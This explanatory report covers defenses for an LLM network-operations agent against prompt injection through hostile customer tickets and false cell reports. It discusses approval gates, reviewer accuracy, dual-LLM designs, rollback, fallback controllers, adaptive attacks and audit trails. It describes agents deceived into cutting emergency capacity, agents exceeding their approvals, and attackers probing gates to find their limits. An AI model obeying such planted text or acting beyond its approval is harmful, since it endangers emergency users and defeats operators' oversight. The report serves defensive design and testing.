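The operator could approve a class of changes in advance, such as any share between 10% and 25% for the logistics slice. The gate would then check a range, which is just as fast. But someone has to decide which values are safe, and a deceived model could still choose the worst value in the range.

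The gate also can't check whether a genuine approval rests on a false diagnosis. The agent might read the hostile ticket, wrongly report that the priority slice is unused, and draft a change. If the engineer trusts the report and approves the change, the approval record is genuine and every check passes. NetInjectBench has no human reviewers, so its results don't cover this case.

An agent can also do more than an approval covers, or act on an approval after conditions have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the agent went beyond its approval. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. The paper's remedy is to check the authorization when the action takes effect. For example, if an engineer approves a capacity cut at noon and a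 fire breaks out at the port at five, the approval should no longer be valid at six.

### How many bad changes human reviewers catch

Human reviewers approve many harmful actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set, often in a way that reviewers could see only from earlier steps. For example, the agent might send an approved recipient a file it had built from forbidden data. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen.

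| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, but the study was too small to be sure (the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The best screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which would add almost an hour a day for an operator with 200 daily approvals. Staff would also reject a few more harmless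 changes.

For the operations agent, such a screen would show that the change takes capacity from the emergency slice, and that the only evidence that the slice is not in use is a customer's ticket. The software can show this only if it records which texts each proposal came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

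People do much worse when harmful requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved its commands. Partway through, the software replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An engineer who approves routine network changes all day is in much the same position as these testers, whereas the volunteers in the other study only reviewed, and half of what they saw was harmful.

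Anthropic had an interest in showing that people perform badly, because it used the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run individual commands, which may mean that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

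Reviewers also need an easy way to check the agent's diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A direct link to the priority slice's traffic history, or the fire service's phone number, could be more useful than a longer explanation from the agent.

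### Giving the agent narrower tools

An operator can rule out some harmful actions by removing tools and options that the agent doesn't need. For example, the operator could limit the slice tool to moving capacity between the logistics slice and ordinary subscribers. A deceived model could still slow down ordinary phones, but it couldn't use the tool to cut the priority slice's capacity.

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026) applies this idea strictly. Its model can make limited queries, request more evidence and propose an action. Only the orchestration software can change the configuration, and only after an operator explicitly approves.

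*MobiLLM* (2025) gives the model more freedom. To respond to a security threat in the radio network, the model plans which actions to take and fills in their parameters, but human-vetted scripts carry them out. If the model can't form a valid plan, it doesn't improvise. The drawback is that staff have to write and maintain the scripts and handle any fault the scripts don't cover.

Evidence on how much narrowing what an agent can do helps comes from outside telecom. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scans an agent's code before deployment and repairs weak points by removing unnecessary permissions, restricting which tools each agent can call and tightening the format of their inputs. On five real applications and a standard benchmark, the repairs stopped every data leak from basic attacks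 and 91% of leaks under harder ones. The repaired applications kept working as intended without a separate runtime monitor. But the software also rewrote prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from narrower permissions. The tests also measured only leaked data, not harmful changes.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of tool

Even with narrow tools, a deceived model can still choose which ones to call. Another approach gives that choice to a model that never reads the ticket. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the basic design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed as the dual-LLM pattern. One model plans the work and calls tools without reading untrusted data. A second model, which can't call tools, reads that data and returns values.

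In the port example, the planning model receives only the engineer's question. It issues commands to fetch recent tickets, have the reading model extract the location and type of fault from each, and request telemetry for those locations. The reading model might return "port, slow uploads". The planning model never receives the request for automated tools to move capacity.

The returned values could still be false, so some systems add information-flow control. The software labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label when it copies or combines the data, and refuses to use data with the wrong label in a sensitive call. A slice share that depends on a customer's ticket would carry the customer's label, so the software would block any sensitive call that used it. In principle, this also works against false evidence that contains no instruction, because the label depends on who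 wrote the text. The research systems CaMeL and FIDES combine labels with separate models.

Diagnosis is a hard case for this design because the right next step often depends on what a ticket contains. If the agent investigates the port or the airport depending on which one the ticket mentions, the customer has some control over the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that usable systems often deliberately relax their guarantees, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions closely. An operator might let ticket text influence which data the agent reads but not which settings it changes. Labels also don't help when a trusted source is wrong. To guard against the partner company's false cell reports, the operator would have to label telemetry by cell owner.

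Defenses vary widely in how much time, token use and money they add. *ToolFence* (2026) ran 200 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with the model Qwen3-max. An undefended agent took 6.3 seconds per task on average, and CaMeL took 81.7. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds because it sends a call for review only if the call doesn't match a plan, and approves the rest without using a model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *SPIDES* (2026), which protects agents that use a web browser, costs an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 with no defense.

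An extra minute may be acceptable when the agent is investigating a congested port. The labels also block legitimate repairs, which is a more serious problem. If a customer correctly reports that a rule is blocking its scanners, a strict system will not change the rule based on that report until a person confirms it.

### Checking a new configuration before it runs

A configuration verifier can examine a change even when there is no approved version to compare it with. Syntax checks are the easiest to run, and they catch a fair number of errors. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, 105 engineers used an assistant that could send commands to real devices, and about 15% of its commands had syntax errors.

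Formal verifiers check what the network would do. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data-plane verification, which checks how the network forwards packets, from control-plane verification, which checks whether a configuration will produce the intended forwarding. The open-source tool Batfish builds a model of the resulting routes from the configuration files, then tests whether traffic can reach its destination, including after a failure (*Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model*, 2025). For the operations agent, Batfish could test whether a new access rule would let contractors' devices reach a protected server.

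A verifier proves only the properties it is given, and only for the network as modeled. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, warn that even a sound check gives no guarantee against stale data, missing parts of the model, bugs in the checker or equipment that fails to carry out the command. For example, a verifier that modeled routes but not the routers' capacity might have approved the change that caused the Rogers outage. A live record of the network, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for NetInspector, reduces the risk of stale data but not the other risks.

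Testing on a copy of the network can reveal problems that a formal model leaves out. *Aether* (2026) finds that physical replicas are the most faithful copies, but they need so many resources that operators can test only a few changes on them. Simulations need fewer resources, but *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) notes that they still take a lot of computation and lack the guarantees of formal methods.

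An LLM can help with verification but shouldn't be the only check. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026) has a model compare Cisco configurations with the original request, and proposes adding a formal verification tool such as Batfish. The model would interpret vague requests, and the tool would enforce correctness.

None of these measures determines how much capacity the fire service needs. A configuration that gives the priority slice 10% of capacity is valid, and a verifier will reject it only if the operator has specified a higher minimum.

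### Small steps, staged rollout and rollback

An operator that can't be sure a change is right can at least keep it small. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, present a system in which an LLM turns an operator's goals into policies for three xApps. One policy sets the size of each step when the system adjusts the signal offset that triggers a handover from one cell to another:

*step = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5)* decibels

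The model effectively chooses only the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, so each step is between 0.5 and 1.5 decibels whatever the model has read. Other software keeps the total offset between −6 and 6 decibels, requires a wait between changes, and limits the number of steps in a given period. Li and colleagues tested the system in a simulated traffic surge with no attacker. The weakest users got faster connections, while the fastest users lost some speed.

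Limits on the values a model can set don't restrict its decisions to act. In the published energy-saving algorithm, the xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep if it is idle or if the LLM recommends it. A deceived model could therefore make the xApp propose putting a busy cell to sleep, and only later safeguards, such as a minimum number of active sectors, could stop it. If the rule required both conditions, a deceived model could do no more than keep an idle cell awake.

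A limit on each change should be paired with a limit on the total change. Suppose the operations agent may cut a slice's share by at most two percentage points, once an hour. A hostile ticket could lead it to cut the priority slice from 30% to 10% in ten steps over nine hours. The delay gives staff time to notice, but only a fixed minimum share stops the decline. These limits also slow legitimate repairs, and a real emergency may need a large change at once.

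In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a few cells and watches them before extending it to more. AT&T's 2024 outage began three minutes after the faulty change, too soon for anyone to react. With stages of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cells and half an hour between them, the last stage would start 90 minutes after the first. That delay is fine for planned work but too long for a repair during an outage.

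Testing a change in a few cells reveals only the harm that occurs during the trial. If no ambulance uses the priority slice during a half-hour trial, cutting the slice's share of capacity will look harmless. The operator would have to simulate emergency traffic or enforce the minimum share regardless of the result.

Rollback restores the earlier settings after a bad change. Bilal and colleagues recommend that a reviewer approve a package containing the proposed change, the checks already done, the rollout plan, the evidence, and the conditions and steps for rollback. The software can then reverse the change without waiting for a decision. Li and colleagues' system can also give a setting an expiry time, after which it reverts automatically. This suits temporary changes, such as extra capacity for an event, as long as the agent can't keep renewing them without approval.

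As the AT&T outage showed, even a quick rollback may not restore service quickly. The rollback command can also fail silently. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) cites an experiment in which the RIC could report a command as successful although the base station never applied it. The operator's software should therefore read the setting back from the base station after every change and every rollback.

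### A fixed fallback for fast radio control

People and slow verifiers can't check decisions that the near-real-time RIC makes several times a second. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, put a conventional program between the xApps and the base station. The xApps, some of which use LLMs, can't send commands. They can only request targets, such as a data rate for some users or a cap on a cell's energy use. The program chooses an action from the set

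*H = P ∩ R*

where *P* contains the actions that are physically possible and *R* those that obey the operator's rules. The rules include a minimum rate for protected users and a limit on how much any setting can change between decisions. The program meets as many of the xApps' targets as it can, in an order of priority that the operator sets, but never leaves *H* to do so.

The program never waits for an LLM. If the calculation takes too long, it uses a standby action it has already checked, or repeats the previous action if that is still safe. If neither option is available, it uses a simple baseline that keeps the current cell assignments and meets the minimum rates with as little power as possible.

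Xia and colleagues corrupted the xApps' requests to imitate LLM errors. In simulation, xTRUCE always kept protected users at or above their minimum rate. Carrying out the requests directly let these users fall below it in 30% to 86% of decision periods. Scaling the requests down to fit the physical limits was worse, at 65% to 92%, because it ignored which users the operator had promised to protect.

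The program also ran over the air with one cell and four devices, making a decision every tenth of a second. The calculation took a median of 13.3 milliseconds, but 10.7% finished late. The program used a fallback whenever a calculation finished late or without a verified result, which happened in about 17% of the 540 periods. It stayed within the limits throughout. The calculation gets slower as the network grows. In simulations that allowed a full second for each decision, it finished in time in every period with five users but in only 71% of periods with 30.

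The protection leaves other users with slower service. When the researchers overloaded the simulated network, the protected users kept their rates, while the others fell as much as 21.7 Mbps short of a 24 Mbps target.

A fallback also needs a safe state to return to. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), the fast controller keeps following its last validated plan if the LLM stops responding, and the slower agent returns to the last vetted policy. This protects the network from an unresponsive model, but if a hostile ticket influenced the last policy and the checks missed it, the fallback will keep the harmful setting in place. A default that engineers wrote themselves is safer, even if it performs worse.

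The guarantee in xTRUCE depends on honest measurements, so a partner's false cell reports could still undermine it. It also assumes that at least one safe action always exists, and the simulations excluded cases in which the minimum rates were physically impossible. If a storm disables two of the port's cells, meeting every minimum may be impossible, and the operator needs to have decided beforehand which one to give up.

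## Testing the system and deciding how much authority to grant

Every control on the operations agent depends on an assumption. The policy gate works only if nobody can falsify its approval records, xTRUCE works only if its measurements are accurate, and a rollback works only if the base station carries it out. The operator can test each assumption. For example, testers can try to edit an approval record from the agent's own account, send false cell reports, or make a test base station ignore a rollback command and check whether the software detects the failure.

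### What each level of autonomy requires

Bilal and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy. A copilot searches and summarizes, and an analyst also runs diagnostic queries and compares explanations. Both work at the read level. A planner-executor drafts changes and may apply a limited set of approved ones, so it covers the propose level and part of the apply level. A closed-loop controller continuously detects and fixes faults without a person approving each change.

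They attach an assurance contract to each level *k*:

*C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)*

*T* is the set of tools the agent may use, *R* the evidence it must collect, *G* the gates it can't bypass, *U* the rules for rollout, rollback and audit, and *B* the budgets that cap its tool calls, text, time and risk. The table summarizes the first four.

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, recovery and records |
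|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summaries | The source and age of each item | Redaction and mandatory citations | A record of its queries |
| Analyst | Also diagnostic queries | Several explanations, checked against contrary evidence | Rules for stopping and calling a person | A report that includes rejected explanations |
| Planner-executor | Also drafting changes and applying approved types | The exact change, its preconditions, its risk and a way to undo it | Independent checks of policy and network behavior | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed change record |
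| Closed-loop controller | Continuous changes of a few kinds | Live monitoring, a defined trigger, proof of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback | Signed action log, scheduled audits |

An agent can break its contract even when the network ends up working. The operations agent fails the trial if it relieves congestion at the port without checking the load on the priority slice, because skipping that check could cut off an ambulance crew the next day.

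The contract is a proposed template, and published systems fall far short of testing all of it. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources and found 28 that directly evaluate an LLM or agent on network or IT operations. Only 13 of those describe complete operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts, five planner-executors and no broad closed-loop controller. Six of the eight read-level systems (the copilot and the analysts) had run in production settings. Only one of the five planner-executors had comparable evidence from real operations, and the other four ran in controlled environments. None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback.

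The review may have missed systems that companies haven't described in papers. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian does change a live network without approval for each change, but the company's early results show only how many actions the agent took, not how many were mistakes.

### From written questions to a live trial

Bilal and colleagues arrange evaluations in five steps of increasing realism. The examples below apply them to the operations agent.

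| Step | What testers do | Example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | Ask about fixed logs, tickets or configurations | What does this alarm mean? | Whether the agent looks for evidence |
| Trace replay | Score the agent's sequence of tool calls | Did it check the priority slice's traffic? | What its changes would do |
| Sandbox | Let it change a simulated network | Apply new slice shares at a simulated port | Live data that shifts or goes missing |
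| Live testbed | Run it on active test equipment and cause faults | Disable a cell during a diagnosis | Real customers |
| Canary | Change a small part of the live network, with rollback conditions set beforehand | Change one cell for half an hour | Harm that appears later or only at scale |

NetInjectBench is among the least realistic tests, since its models choose a single call to a mock tool. PromptGuard and xTRUCE used testbeds, but none of the three ran a canary deployment in an operator's network.

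At each step, testers should run every case with and without a hostile ticket or false measurement. They should also report how often the agent refused legitimate work, because an agent can avoid acting on hostile tickets by refusing every request. Testers can tell whether the LLM helps by comparing the agent with conventional software, and whether a control helps by running the agent with and without it.

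Testers also need to know whether the agent stops when it lacks evidence. In an invented example from Bilal and colleagues, testers remove an essential type of evidence from 50 of 100 incidents. The agent stops or calls a person in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and in 6 of the 50 complete ones. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 84% and 12%, or 0.72. At the port, testers could hide the priority slice's traffic data and see whether the agent asks for help or accepts the claim in the ticket that nobody uses the slice.

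### Testing the rollback

Automatic rollback needs its own test, and a single success rate can hide whether the software leaves harmful changes in place or reverses healthy ones. Bilal and colleagues illustrate this with 40 trial rollouts of an access-list change in an emulated network. Testers insert a fault into 20 of the rollouts and leave the other 20 healthy. In the invented results, the software reverses 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the healthy ones.

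The software catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly reverses 10% of the healthy ones. Its overall rollback rate of 50% doesn't measure its accuracy, because software that reversed half of the harmful changes and half of the healthy ones would have the same rate.

Twenty trials of each kind are also very few. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals run from about 70% to 97% for the share of harmful changes caught, and from about 3% to 30% for the share of healthy changes reversed.

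In a live network, most changes are healthy, so a larger share of rollbacks would be mistaken than in the example. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful. At the same rates, the software would reverse 9 of these and 99 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its rollbacks would undo a real fault. Engineers might reasonably start overriding the software.

The trial should also measure the time until service returns. Bilal and colleagues set a 60-second deadline in their example, but a small emulated network wouldn't reproduce the flood of reconnecting devices that prolonged AT&T's outage. If the software uses cell reports to detect harm, testers should include false reports, because a partner that can make its cell look healthy might prevent a rollback.

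### What zero failures prove

A policy gate with a real failure rate could still have passed all 240 attacks that Shayoni and colleagues ran, by luck. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* attacks without a success is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 240, this is about 9%, so the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 1%. The Wilson method gives an upper limit after zero failures of

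*z² / (n + z²)*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 240 trials, this gives the 1.58% that Shayoni and colleagues report.

To show with 95% confidence that the gate's failure rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a gate that failed 0.1% of the time would pass that many in a row only 5% of the time (*0.999ⁿ = 0.05*). The Wilson formula would require about 3,840 because it comes from a two-sided interval. If the gate fails once, the operator needs roughly 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

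If customers submitted one hostile ticket a day, a 1.58% failure rate would mean nearly six successful attacks a year, while a 0.1% rate would mean about one every three years.

The 240 trials weren't fully independent. If the three models had always produced the same result, there would effectively have been only 80 trials, and the upper limit would rise to 4.6%. The gate is also the same program each time, so repeating the same kind of request reveals little. Testers would probably learn more by trying to corrupt the gate's records.

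### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Even 3,000 independent trials cover only the attacks the testers chose. An attacker can study each refusal, change the next attempt, and reuse whatever works. Suppose a gate fails to check one field, and one in 10,000 randomly chosen requests would expose the flaw. A test with 3,000 such requests would miss it about 74% of the time, but an attacker who found it could exploit it on every attempt.

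Defenses that score well on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 12 included Spotlighting, which Shayoni and colleagues tested with fixed attacks.

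Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones against the small models that many telecom systems use, though the gap is smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Some of the defenses that performed best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

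Checks outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense setups, using an LLM to revise the attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code blocked every attempt in 15,000 attacks. But the attacks tried to extract secrets, and a program can search an answer for a known secret fairly easily. It is harder for a filter to determine whether a slice share is harmful.

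It's less clear how well gates on an agent's actions resist an attacker who knows their rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as an open question and proposes a test in which the attacker optimizes text against the gate, forges labels that show where data came from, persuades the human approver, and probes the gate to learn from its behavior. For the operations agent, testers could disguise the logistics company's ticket as an engineer's note, or submit many slightly different slice shares to find the permitted range.

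An operator should give its own testers the gate's code and the threat register, and record how much effort their first successful attack takes. A month without one is useful evidence, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

### What to monitor and record

Some attacks will get past the tests, so the operator also has to monitor the agent in service. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists warning signs for 14 kinds of threat. For prompt injection, these include commands in a field that should contain only data, unusually long tool results, and documents that often turn up before safety violations. The paper argues for monitoring but doesn't measure how many attacks it would catch.

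To catch false evidence, Bilal and colleagues suggest checking whether metrics, traces and logs agree. The software raises a warning if they differ by more than a threshold, which engineers set beforehand using clean data. If a partner's cell reports light traffic while neighboring equipment records heavy traffic, the agent could lose its authority to change shares until someone investigates. But agreement doesn't prove the data is true, since several sources can repeat the same error.

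After a harmful change, investigators need to reconstruct what the agent read and did. The minimum audit record that Bilal and colleagues recommend contains:

- the version of the policy in force
- the identity and origin of each piece of evidence the agent retrieved
- every tool call, with its inputs and results
- the change the agent proposed and the change the system made
- the results of the checks that allowed it

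For the hostile ticket, this record would connect the new slice share to the logistics company. The operator should also log whether reviewers accepted, edited, rejected or overrode each proposal, and record emergency bypasses separately.

An intruder might try to alter these records. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The operator has to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere the intruder can't reach, or the intruder could recalculate the whole chain undetected.

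Detailed records create a privacy problem because they may contain subscribers' locations, phone numbers and complaints. Bilal and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary personal data before the model sees it and limiting how long the operator keeps the rest. An operator could store a ticket's identifier in the audit record and restrict access to the ticket's full text.

### When to revise the threat model

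Test results apply to a particular combination of model, tools, data and permissions. When one of these changes, the operator has to reconsider the assumptions behind the results.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the model believes planted text or misreads requests | Attack and translation tests, with the same cases on both versions |
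| New tool | The list of changes an attacker can cause | The threat register and permission tests |
| New data source | The map of who can write to the agent's prompt | The input map and tests with hostile text |
| More authority | The estimates of harm, and how many errors reviewers catch | The risk ranking, rollback tests and canary |

A new model can be worse in one respect even if it is more capable overall, so an operator can't assume that the old model's test results apply to it.

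Other changes are easier to overlook. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list updates to the searchable document store and to configuration among the causes of drift, in which a system's behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested. A tool's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The operator could record the version of every component with the test results, and automatically return the agent to the propose level when the versions in use no longer match that record. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before updating it.

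### The dispute over wider autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy point mainly to speed and cost. TM Forum's scale of network autonomy runs up to Level 5. Developing Telecoms explains that at Level 4, AI takes control of decisions in specific scenarios. In *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, a release carried by Fierce Network, TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, says progress toward that level brings better customer experience, lower costs and greater sustainability. TM Forum isn't an independent judge, since it set the Level 4 target and supplied the benchmarking tools.

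Not all of these benefits require the apply level. According to TeckNexus' *AI Agents Solved Telecom’s Automation Problem*, Nokia's agents, built with Google's Gemini models, cut fault-resolution times by more than half in early results, and sometimes by as much as 80%. A person still approves every step. The figures are the vendors' own, but they suggest that an operator can save much of the time by automating diagnosis while keeping human approval. Removing the approver helps most when even a short wait is harmful, such as when a crowd overloads a cell.

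A better argument for autonomy is that people who approve routine requests all day miss most of the dangerous ones. An operator may therefore gain more from a good policy gate than from another human approval step. However, this supports replacing the approver only where a gate can check what the approver was supposed to check, and no gate can yet verify a customer's account of a fault.

Equipment makers and operators mostly describe a cautious approach. Ericsson's *Adapting agentic AI* says human oversight will remain essential as operators move toward greater autonomy. Cisco is building around suggested fixes, confidence scores and human validation, according to RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026). Marton Sabli, a head of architecture at the Nordic operator Telia, says in an interview that the company is "at the beginning of this journey" and started with simple agents (Pearce, *Telia's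 path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks*, 2026).

NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* places today's automation at Level 2 or 3 and calls the path to Level 4 credible. Its conditions for reaching Level 4 include secure identities for agents, auditable execution, validation on a digital copy of the network and practical human controls. These overlap heavily with the assurance contract, so the disagreement is more about how close operators are to meeting them than about whether they are necessary.

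TM Forum's *ANL4 deployment at scale is limited until it can be trusted* describes a lack of confidence in AI-driven operations as one of the core obstacles to Level 4. Developing Telecoms reports that Willetts told the group's 2026 conference that 72% of enterprises report high trust in their agents, but only 18% can offer evidence ready for a regulator. The figures cover enterprises generally, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the agents are unsafe. But an operator without such evidence would struggle to justify giving an agent more authority.

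*If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* outlines a TM Forum project's system that admits only approved agents, checks their actions against policy, monitors what they do and keeps proof of critical decisions. Patricia Díez Muñoz, a security director at Telefónica, says operators must be able to "prove what actually happened" before they will trust agents. The project team demonstrated the system at a conference, but the public description includes no attack tests or error rates.

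The system would make impostor agents and forbidden actions harder to hide, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the hostile ticket. If the ticket succeeded, the operator would have an accurate record of a bad decision. That record would help the operator correct the decision, but the correction might come too late for the ambulance crews.

### Choosing the operations agent's authority

Bilal and colleagues propose a score that could help decide which changes need a person:

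*Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)*

*Blast* is how much of the network the change could affect, *Novelty* is how different it is from changes known to be safe, and *Coverage* is how well the tests exercise the parts the change touches. The operator chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. If the score exceeds a limit for the agent's level of autonomy, the gate blocks the change.

Because the terms are added together, a familiar, well-tested change can get a low score even if it could disable the whole network, as Rogers's upgrade did. A separate limit on *Blast* would catch such changes.

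This suggests giving the operations agent different authority for different actions. The agent can read tickets and telemetry, with limits on private data. After sandbox and canary tests, it could temporarily shift small amounts of capacity between the logistics slice and ordinary subscribers, because a gate can keep the shifts within a set range and the software can reverse a mistake. It should propose changes to access rules and the priority slice but not apply them, and the gate should enforce the priority slice's minimum share even after a person approves a change. The agent does not need access to the core routers.

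The operator can start by running the agent at the propose level. A low rejection rate there is encouraging only if the engineers actually check the proposals, so testers should occasionally insert a harmful one and make sure that nobody can apply it. An agent that passes this stage could gain authority over one type of change in a few cells.

The operator must also be able to take that authority back. Bilal and colleagues recommend regular manual exercises, though they found no long-term study of how working with LLM agents affects engineers' skills. If nobody on the night shift has rebalanced slices by hand for a year, the port could have no one able to do it after a misbehaving agent is switched off.
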